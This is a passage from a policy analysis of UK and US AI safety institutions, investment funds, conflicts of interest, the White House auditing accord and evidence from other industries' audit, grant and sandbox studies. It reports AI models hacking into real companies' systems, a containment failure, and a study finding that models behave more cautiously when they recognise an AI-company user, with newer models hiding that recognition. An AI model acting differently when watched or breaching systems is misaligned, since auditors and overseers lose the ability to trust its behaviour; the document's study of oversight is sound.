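Agon comes closest to being a safety company, because armed forces could use its simulations to find out how an AI system behaves before relying on it. But its customers want weapons and defences that work, and that is only part of what AISI means by safety.

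A safety condition would make more sense for Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on new ways for AI to learn, than for a chip designer or a drug company. The fund could require such a company to let AISI test any powerful model before release. AISI would then have a contractual right to test, which it lacks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The condition would be most useful if it came early, before the company had other investors to turn to.

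The effect a condition could have depends on how much the company needs the support. Fractile raised more than £500 million in the round that the fund joined, so a stake of £10 million, the top of the usual range, would have been at most 2% of the round. Fractile could easily have turned the fund down if it demanded too much. The fund has more bargaining power when it offers free computing. In its first three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). With demand that high, the supercomputers would probably stay in use even if the fund added a fifth criterion on safety.

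### Did the state's money bring in private money?

British AI startups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. The £500 million fund equals about one month of investment at that rate, so it is unlikely to have changed the total much.

The effect of state investment on a company probably depends on the company's age. Fractile's round valued it at more than £5 billion and included the well-known investors CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If Fractile had already decided how much to raise, each public pound replaced a private one. Agon's $70 million round also included several private backers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund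 backing British autonomous defence*. The state's stake could have reassured them, since Agon sells to armed forces, but they may have decided to invest before the state did.

Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) describes the companies announced in May as early-stage, where a public investor has a better chance of adding something. Even there, a fund that offers market terms is offering what a company could often get from the market. The computing, visas and contracts are harder to replace. techUK reaches much the same view. It calls the fund's new money "modest by global AI investment standards" and thinks the interesting question is whether startups get from a pilot project to a real contract. (Its members would benefit from those contracts, and it had asked for the extra procurement money.)

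The fund has changed where some public money goes, and hardly any of that money has gone to companies that check AI systems. None of this is evidence about safety research or how frontier developers behave.

### People who move between government, companies and investors

The fund's chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, so he could in principle steer public money towards companies that Balderton owns or wants to buy into, which would raise their value. ITPro reported that other staff would come from AISI. They should be good at questioning startups about safety. But if one of the fund's companies ever builds a frontier model, AISI will be testing a model made by a company that the government partly owns.

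The fund guards against conflicts of interest mainly through recusal. The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, takes no part in decisions that affect her own interests, an arrangement agreed with the ministry's most senior official. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* adds that civil servants and outside experts interviewed her, and that ministers had no role in choosing her. According to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, a committee she chairs can approve investments up to a set limit and reports every month to the board of British Technology Investments Limited, and a separate strategy board oversees the whole programme.

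Recusal works for a vote on one company but is less effective for earlier choices, such as which sectors to favour or whom to hire. Outsiders can check recusals only if the fund publishes who stepped back and when, and secrecy about the size of each stake makes checking harder.

Matt Clifford was a technology investor throughout his time in a series of public AI roles. He was the prime minister's representative to the Bletchley summit and joined the advisory board of the new AI Safety Institute the day after it ended. He then led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). He also chaired ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's public funders. Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded, held stakes in 449 technology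 companies, and he had dozens more in his own name. DSIT refused to publish the full list, which came out only through a freedom of information request by Democracy for Sale, reported in *Revealed*.

In early September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported the company's assurances that he would recuse himself from anything involving Anthropic and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and programme spending. A government department had approved the arrangement, but it lasted five days, until Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*,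 noted a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs. Both had to accept a two-year ban on lobbying, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. If the bans ran from July 2024, when their government lost office, they have already ended.

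Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, argued that British startups would now be competing against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to champion them. City AM was less critical, accepting that companies are partly buying access but suggesting that they also want people who understand how governments make decisions while AI rules are still being written.

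These links prove that people had the opportunity, and sometimes a financial reason, to favour a company, but not that anyone did. In AISI's case, later events are evidence against capture. Anthropic hired Clifford in the same week that it launched Mythos 5.1, which AISI could not test, whereas a company with privileged influence in London might have been expected to protect the institute's access. In October AISI published its study of how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets, and a captured institute would have been slower to publish.

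Clifford's job is to talk to governments, so any influence he has would show up in whether ministers introduce an AI bill, what the bill contains and which companies get public contracts, not in AISI's test reports. Ministers have not committed to a bill, but they were already reluctant before Anthropic hired him.

The investment links are easier to test. As an invented example, suppose Balderton had stakes in 10% of the startups that could reasonably apply to Sovereign AI, and the fund backed 20 companies. By chance alone, about two of the 20 would be Balderton companies, and there would be about a 4% chance of five or more. Even five would not prove favouritism, because good venture capital firms tend to invest in good companies. An investigator would have to compare Balderton's companies with equally strong applicants that the fund turned down, and only the government has those records.

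### The British market for AI assurance

Governments can also help create customers for companies that check AI systems. The UK has tried harder than most to build an industry around AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and certification. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the government set out plans to professionalise the market and announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of checking AI.

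Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year added to the economy. They link these jobs to the network of firms and research groups that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. This gives the public bodies too much credit, because the government published its market study in November 2024, only a year after the summit, and some of the organisations are much older. Faculty AI, which they give as an example, dates from 2014. The job count also depends on how the government treated consultancies whose staff spend only part of their time checking AI systems.

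The forecast is more doubtful than the count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a government calculation that British assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 "with the right interventions". To reach that from £1 billion in 2024, the industry would have to grow by about 65% a year for six years, or by about 31% a year if it had until 2035. £20 billion would be roughly a tenth of the highest global projection for 2030, $276 billion.

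A forecast like this depends heavily on the share of AI spending that goes on assurance, meaning checks on AI systems. In an invented example where British organisations spend £200 billion a year on AI, the assurance market is worth £20 billion if the share is 10% and £4 billion if it is 2%. Nobody knows the share, because few organisations are yet obliged to buy assurance. The forecast is also conditional on government action. It describes what ministers hope their policies will achieve, so using it as evidence that the policies work would be circular.

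The £11 million fund behind the roadmap is small, equal to about 1% of the industry's present annual output. techUK complained after the October budget that the roadmap still had no funding line of its own, though techUK also has an interest here as a named delivery partner.

Public contracts would be a better sign of government influence than forecasts, since a startup can hire staff on the strength of a contract, but few are on record. HM Treasury said that part of the new procurement money would pay for work on AI security, assurance and safe adoption. But the first two contracts, announced in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, went to Arondite and Doubleword under the defence and computing challenges. The government had not announced a winner for the safe agents challenge by then. AISI does work with private specialists, such as SpecterOps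 on its Zero Energy range, but they help with AISI's own tests, and this does not make other organisations buy tests.

Procurement could do more if AISI helped to set requirements for assurance firms, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing laboratories and inspectors, would approve the firms that met them. Public bodies could then buy from a list of approved firms, and the firms could show the same certificate to private customers. The plan is sensible, but ministers would need to widen AISI's role beyond security research.

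### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the US, the largest push towards private auditing came from the president's office. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, which National Law Review sets out:

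1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
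4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

AISI attacks a model's safeguards and reports whether they hold. In the third layer, an auditor under the accord would instead check that the company's own controls work as designed, so a company with weak but well-run controls might pass unless the auditor also judges the design.

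The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach, which the president described as "self-policing", with the voluntary testing regime the government set up in June.

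The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and its Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
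| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee that will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor who starts in December may therefore be asked to advise on the standards and later to judge them, which is a conflict of interest in any audit. However, an early auditor could also warn a company that a proposed standard is too vague to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone has examined any of its controls.

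Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have hired auditors without the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, and OpenAI had supported compulsory audits in July. xAI is a better test of the accord's effect, since in 2025 it dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. If it hires a serious auditor by the end of December, the White House can claim much of the credit, although the summer's hacking incidents also put pressure on every developer.

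Neither AISI nor CAISI has a formal role in the accord. The White House collected the signatures, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence agreed the dates, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. The safety bodies may have made the accord easier to reach by showing that outsiders can test frontier models usefully. Even so, it is evidence of what a president can get from companies in a single meeting, and only weak evidence of a testing centre's influence.

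### Where the money for private evaluators came from

Vals AI, a startup that measures how well AI models do professional work, raised $40 million in a funding round. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has commitments of roughly $71 million, compared with the $13.6 million it received in 2024. In each case, the growth has a simpler explanation than the accord or the government testing programmes.

Companies want what Vals AI sells whether or not they worry about safety. A law firm choosing between three models needs to know which makes the fewest mistakes, and as more firms buy AI, more of them will pay to find out. General spending on AI is therefore enough to explain the investment. The accord could still have raised the value of such a company, because the same staff and software could also test safeguards, but the market it creates directly is small. If each of the six signatories paid an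 auditor a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would spend $30 million in total. That is less than the $40 million round, so its investors must be expecting many more customers.

METR is a nonprofit, so its backers are donors who expect no return. The growth of AI safety philanthropy probably explains most of its funding, since Coefficient Giving alone was on track to triple its commitments in 2026. The two METR figures are also not directly comparable, because one counts commitments, which donors often spread over several years, and the other counts income in 2024. If the commitments covered three years, METR would have about $24 million a year, which is less than double its 2024 income rather than five times as much.

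The effect of incidents is harder to separate from that of public action, because the two came so close together. In the summer of 2026, models broke into real companies' systems, AISI had its own containment failure, Amodei's essay appeared, and then the accord followed. Companies that had just read about the break-ins had a reason to buy testing and monitoring without any prompting from a government. The accord mentions models that hack into systems, which suggests that the incidents shaped it too. If so, the incidents led to both the private spending and the public promises, and the order in which these came is little evidence that one caused the other.

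Public action has plausibly had some effect on the market. The £11 million fund pays for assurance work directly. The accord sets a deadline for hiring auditors, without which some signatories would have hired them later or not at all. AISI's free Inspect toolkit saves new testing firms the cost of building their own, though nobody has measured how much. Together, these effects are probably smaller than the growth in demand from businesses using more AI.

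Growth in the private market could also hurt the public testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI attracts top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. Newly funded evaluators and the six companies' internal safety teams will try to hire the same people. AISI's alignment leaders have already left for a better-funded nonprofit.

### Who should choose, pay and approve the auditors?

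Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that there is no government-appointed auditor or set testing method. Nobody has defined who counts as independent, and the companies do not have to publish the reports. The National Law Review, which broadly welcomes the accord, calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement but also its main weakness. Auditors who depend on their clients for fees have an incentive to be lenient, which the accord does nothing to remove.

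Many of the people asking for stricter rules sell audits themselves.

| Speaker | Commercial interest | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avani Desai, Schellman | Sells accredited AI audits | Minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review for auditors |
| Patrick Sullivan, A-LIGN | Sells audits of technology companies | Rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones |
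| Maurice Chiodo, University of Cambridge | Has audited about 30 AI companies | Auditors need access to staff, but sitting among them weakens their judgement |
| Lilian Edwards, Newcastle University | Directs a consultancy | Placing auditors inside companies invites "cultural capture" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Runs a company that would hire auditors | Evaluators inside the company, free to publish but subject to some redactions |

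Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, made the most detailed case. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the biggest risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their business links with a client before starting, use defined criteria, state what they did not examine and be free to report findings that the developer disputes.

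Desai's firm would gain from such rules because it is already accredited and newer competitors are not. Accreditation costs money, and a small evaluator that knows a lot about AI but little about audit paperwork might be shut out. Desai accepts part of this objection. She says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system, and that requirements should remain practical for smaller developers.

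The argument does not depend on who makes it. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one costs $500,000 (both prices are invented), and both count equally under the accord. A developer that only wants to meet the deadline saves $2.5 million by choosing the superficial audit, and careful auditors either cut corners or lose the work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Sullivan, makes the same point from the auditors' side. According to its subtitle, a credible market protects the public and also protects good auditors from being undercut. Both benefits could be real, although the second goes to auditors.

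The experts disagree more about access. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that Amodei was being "extremely naive". In his view, giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need to talk to people. But auditors who work in the company's offices and socialise with its staff will find it hard to criticise them.

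AISI faces the same trade-off. Chiodo also rejects the right to redact. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redaction is hard to avoid, since publishing a method for breaking a model's safeguards would help criminals. As a compromise, a public body such as AISI or CAISSI could read the full report and confirm that the company had removed only what it was entitled to remove, but the accord gives no public body that job.

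Even a well-paid, independent auditor may struggle to assess a model. Krywko reported on an August study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Auditors may therefore see better behaviour than customers do if the model recognises them as auditors.

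Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real conversations would be enough, because they do not reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make audits expensive and worsen the shortage of qualified people.

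### What insurers and investors ask for

Insurers could become a third kind of customer for audits. Their interests differ from the developer's, because an insurer that has to pay when an AI system fails wants to know about the flaws beforehand. Desai mentions an early product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which is an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data, with AIUC's own certificate, AIUC-1, which involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

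The quarterly retests are an improvement on most audits, since a model can change a lot in a year. But the product is for companies that sell agents to other businesses. Insurance works best for losses that a customer can measure and claim, such as a database that an agent deleted. It would do little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the victims are not the policyholders and no insurer could cover the damage. AISI concentrates on those risks, so insurance is unlikely to replace it.

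Buyers ask for audits for similar commercial reasons. Desai says executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. This is a seller's account of what her customers want, but it is plausible because companies already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports.

Less is on record about investors. HM Treasury claims, without offering evidence, that its spending on AI security "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". Sovereign AI provides the most detailed public account of what an investor asks of AI startups. It has its own reasons to care about safety, but its published criteria for free computing omit it. Private funds may ask harder questions confidentially. The best evidence of this would be clauses in investment agreements that let investors withhold money after a failed test or a serious incident.

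The companies will hire their first auditors before anyone settles these arguments, and under the accord they will pay those auditors directly. Field experiments in other industries give a better idea of how much direct payment affects what auditors report.

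## Experiments and controlled comparisons from other industries

A brief search found no study with a comparison group that measured what a government AI safety body changed at companies or startups, though it could have missed one. The closest, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), examines Project Glasswing, a private programme through which Anthropic gave 13 firms access to its AI for cyber defence in April and May 2026. The study compares the vulnerabilities these firms disclosed with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which were ineligible because Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies. The comparison is valid only if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate, which is a strong assumption for firms in such different markets.

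A similar study of the US testing centre would be even harder because all five major US developers have signed agreements with it, so there is no comparable group without one. Researchers have done better-controlled studies of auditors, grants, supervised trials and regulation in other industries.

### Auditors whom the client did not choose

Since 1996, high-polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, as AI companies will under the White House accord. In theory, auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

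Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly put half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from $700 per audit for the least accurate to $1,050 for the most accurate.

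The table gives the share of readings for soot and dust that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for this pollutant, while rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal, and the new rules cut that to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. The incentives therefore changed what auditors did, and the result does not depend on better auditors having joined the scheme.

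About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the regulator was much more likely to act against large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

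The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for honesty. Capping the few most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings genuine. They also tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor can pocket higher pay without doing better work if nobody rechecks it, and rechecks do little if lenient auditors still win the next contract.

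Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the regulator approved the reforms in 2012, but random assignment and fixed fees began only in 2015, after a court agreed. On-site rechecks had not started by 2019. Two other states considered the model but kept their old rules. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the auditor chooses who audits whom, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes. The trial does not show that this reduced version works as well as the full package.

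The finding about auditors carries over to AI fairly well. The accord has the two features that went wrong in Gujarat: auditors depend on the client for work, and nobody independently rechecks their findings. AI auditors may have more reputation to lose, since there are few of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but note that recent American history suggests this is not enough. Rechecking could be easier for AI, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and give it to a second team, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

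The fall in pollution is a poor guide to the accord's likely effects, because it depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down. Under the accord, an honest report of weak safeguards goes to a committee of the company's own board.

Market size also affects how well rechecks work. Suppose inspectors recheck one client in five. An auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of having at least one rechecked, while an AI auditor with a single client has a 20% chance. A public body would therefore have to recheck nearly every AI audit, which is affordable with only six companies. Random assignments would also have to last longer than a year if auditors need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits.

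### Grant winners and the firms that narrowly missed

A US Department of Energy programme for small firms gives the clearest evidence on what public grants add. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants the budget will cover. Each competition averages 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Firms ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

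In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports a rise from 10% to 19%. The grants were small, at most $150,000 in 2013. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 applicants between 1995 and 2013. It found that winners had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without a grant.

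Larger grants did much less. Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had no measurable effect except a small one on patents, according to Howell's summary of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Part of the reason was that almost 40% of the first-stage winners did not apply, and a disproportionate number of those had already found venture capital.

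The first grants helped young and cash-poor firms most, which fits the prediction that grants add most where applicants have no other offer of money. For each award a firm had already won, the effect on its patents fell by 20%. Among larger firms that won many awards, public money seems to have crowded out private money. (Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times.)

Howell thinks the award's effect probably came from the money itself, which paid for about nine months of proof-of-concept work, rather than from certifying quality to private funders.

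Howell's work on the US Air Force suggests that the wording of a call for proposals also matters. The Air Force ran its usual competitions, on narrowly specified topics, alongside open ones in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed. Winning an open competition increased a firm's chances of raising venture capital and of selling its technology to the military, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. Open competitions had this advantage even among firms that had applied to both kinds.

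Santoleri et al. list five studies of research grants that found no effect, alongside several that found one. Venture capital is a reasonable measure of progress for energy startups, which aim to sell products, but it is less suitable for AI safety work. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant will probably never raise venture capital, and a startup that raises it may not have made anyone safer.

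Howell and colleagues also studied a group more like the academics AISI funds. They followed the staff of research grants at 22 universities when federal funding fell. Researchers who lost this funding published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and were twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, partly because they moved to private funders, whose contracts more often claim ownership of the results. That suggests company money would not fully replace public money even if total spending stayed the same. It is also a reason to check who owns the results when OpenAI's contribution passes through a public scheme.

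The method of comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed applies to AI better than the numerical results do. The £200,000 cap on AISI's Challenge Fund is close to the size of grant that worked in energy, but nobody has made this comparison for the fund's applicants.

### A regulator that supervises trials

In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a "regulatory sandbox", in which young financial companies test a product on a limited number of customers under supervision. A case officer helps each firm with the rules, and the trial lasts six months. The FCA gives no money, so any effect on investment must come from its advice or its apparent approval.

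*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the 118 firms in the first five intakes of the UK financial regulator's sandbox, with a main sample of the 56 that had usable data. Because firms entered at different times, it could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would join later. As a check, it also matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered. In both comparisons, firms raised roughly 15% more capital after entry, and their chance of raising any in a given quarter rose by about half, from a base of 6%. The effect appeared within months and faded after about two years. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

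The rise in the chance of raising money is easier to trust than the 15% figure, which depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars. This is because most firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the researchers handled the zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus the amount. They report that other methods gave similar results.

Selection bias is the larger concern, since the FCA picks firms whose ideas it considers new and useful. Comparing early entrants with later ones partly addresses this, because the FCA chose both. But firms may apply when they are about to look for investors anyway. The researchers found no rise in funding before entry, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

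Entry to the FCA's sandbox helped small, young firms most and brought in more foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a company. It helped firms less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. These patterns suggest that the FCA's approval gave investors information about firms and that its advice saved firms legal trouble. Approval apparently mattered here but not for the energy grants, possibly because investors learn more from a firm's six months under supervision than from its place on a list of winners.

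A startup might therefore find it easier to raise money if AISI tested it and publicly named it. The effect is likely to be smaller than in finance, because financial firms need the FCA's permission to operate and so value help in getting it, whereas no AI company needs AISI's permission for anything. AISI also spends most of its testing effort on frontier developers, which investors already know well. Sovereign AI is a better place to look for a similar effect, because it chooses among hundreds of young companies that want free computing power.

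The study measured investment but not safety, so a sandbox that raised investment in harmful products would have looked just as successful. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers.

### Investment after a new law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in April 2016 and enforceable in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology startups with those in the US and the rest of the world. After May 2018, the European startups attracted fewer deals and less money, especially if they were new, handled data or sold to consumers. The effects in the two years between enactment and enforcement were much smaller.

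Accounts differ on how much investment in European startups fell after GDPR. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reports a 36% relative fall. A press release from DCI, which presented the research as a warning about restrictions on data, gives 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. Together, these declines would cut total investment by about half, so the two accounts probably use different measures or versions of the study.

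A follow-up paper narrows the claim. The June 2025 version of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in US startups. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, which could be due to chance. Joint deals between American and European investors became more common, usually with a European investor in the lead.

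The current version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't, to control for anything else that hurt European startups in general in 2018. It finds a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. The best-supported result is now that Americans stepped back from leading deals, which is a narrower claim than a collapse in European investment. Data Catalyst, a data policy organisation, supported some of the researchers from the first version onwards, as *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) disclosed.

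Comparing Europe with the US can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and a new European law leads investors to move ten European deals to the US. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 90 to America's 110, so the comparison shows a fall of 18%. Any study of how a British AI law affected investment would have the same problem if it compared British companies with American ones.

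This evidence doesn't apply directly to AISI or the US centre, which impose no rules, but it matters for the EU's AI Office and for the regulator that British MPs want. Even for them the comparison is loose, because GDPR covered almost every firm that handles personal data, while the proposed rules for frontier AI would cover a handful of very large companies. Two lessons still seem to apply. A study of investment soon after Parliament passed an AI bill would probably find little effect, since investors in Europe reacted mainly to GDPR's enforcement. Part of the cost of GDPR also came from uncertainty about what counted as compliance. A safety body that published clear, tested methods before a law took effect might reduce that cost, as the FCA's case officers seem to have done for financial firms.

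The GDPR studies also measure only lost investment, not any improvement in privacy, so they can't show whether the law was worth having.

### A study that would settle the question for AI

Randomly assigning three of the accord's six signatories to each system would prove little, because companies such as OpenAI and xAI differ in too many ways. Randomising pieces of work within each company would be better.

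In an experiment on auditors, each company could divide a year's audit into 20 parts, one for each combination of model and risk. For ten parts chosen at random, the company would hire whomever it liked, as the accord allows. For the other ten, a public body would assign an evaluator at random from an approved pool and pay a fixed fee from a fund that all six companies had paid into. A second team would then recheck every part on a stored copy of the same model. The main measure would be how many serious flaws the second team found that the auditor had not reported.

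Because its sample is so small, the Glasswing study estimates the effect separately for each company and then tests whether the average differs from zero. Suppose the assigned auditors miss 2, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 1 fewer flaws than the hired ones at the six companies (invented figures). The average is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.6. This excludes zero, so six companies are enough to detect the effect. If the fourth company's result were −3 instead of 0, the average would be 1.0 and the interval would run from −1.2 to 3.2. That includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive. The study could only detect an effect that appeared at nearly every company.

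The experiment sketched earlier, in which government testers get a random half of the misuse categories, would leave some dangers untested. Testers could instead cover every category before release, testing a random half in the first 15 days of a 30-day window and the rest in the last 15. The separate team would attack both halves on day 15. Because both halves would belong to the same model, differences between one month's model and the next would not affect the comparison.

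Neither experiment would measure the harm that people worry about most. If testing cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen from 1% to 0.5%, the expected wait for such an attack would rise from 100 years to 200, and no study could detect that. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard. The Gujarat team had an easier job because it could measure pollution directly.

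Grants would be the cheapest place to start. AISI, or whoever runs its next competition, could rank all the proposals before deciding how many to fund, then follow the projects above and below the cutoff for three years. This would require a single ranking, which the Alignment Project's several funders may not have produced. The sample would also be small. If there were 20 projects on each side of the cutoff, and 90% of the winners went ahead while 50% of the others did so with other money, the difference would be 40 percentage points, give or take 26. The funder would probably miss a true difference of 20 points, so it would have to combine several rounds.

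The obstacle to the auditing experiment is getting the participants to agree to it. In Gujarat, the regulator took part from the start, a senior official was one of the researchers, and plants, auditors and officials all agreed that the old system was failing, according to 3ie. The first contracts under the accord will come too early for any experiment, but the AI companies could agree to assign some of the work at random when they come up for renewal.

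## Comparisons between countries

Differences between countries offer a way to compare the effects of AI safety bodies, since no government has run a controlled experiment on its own body. The most useful difference is in legal power. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, while the UK's AISI and the US centre, CAISI, can only ask for their help. In Asia, several governments run their safety institutes alongside large programmes to build up domestic AI companies.

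### What EU law asks of model providers

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which people can use for many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the European market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, have outside experts test the model, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

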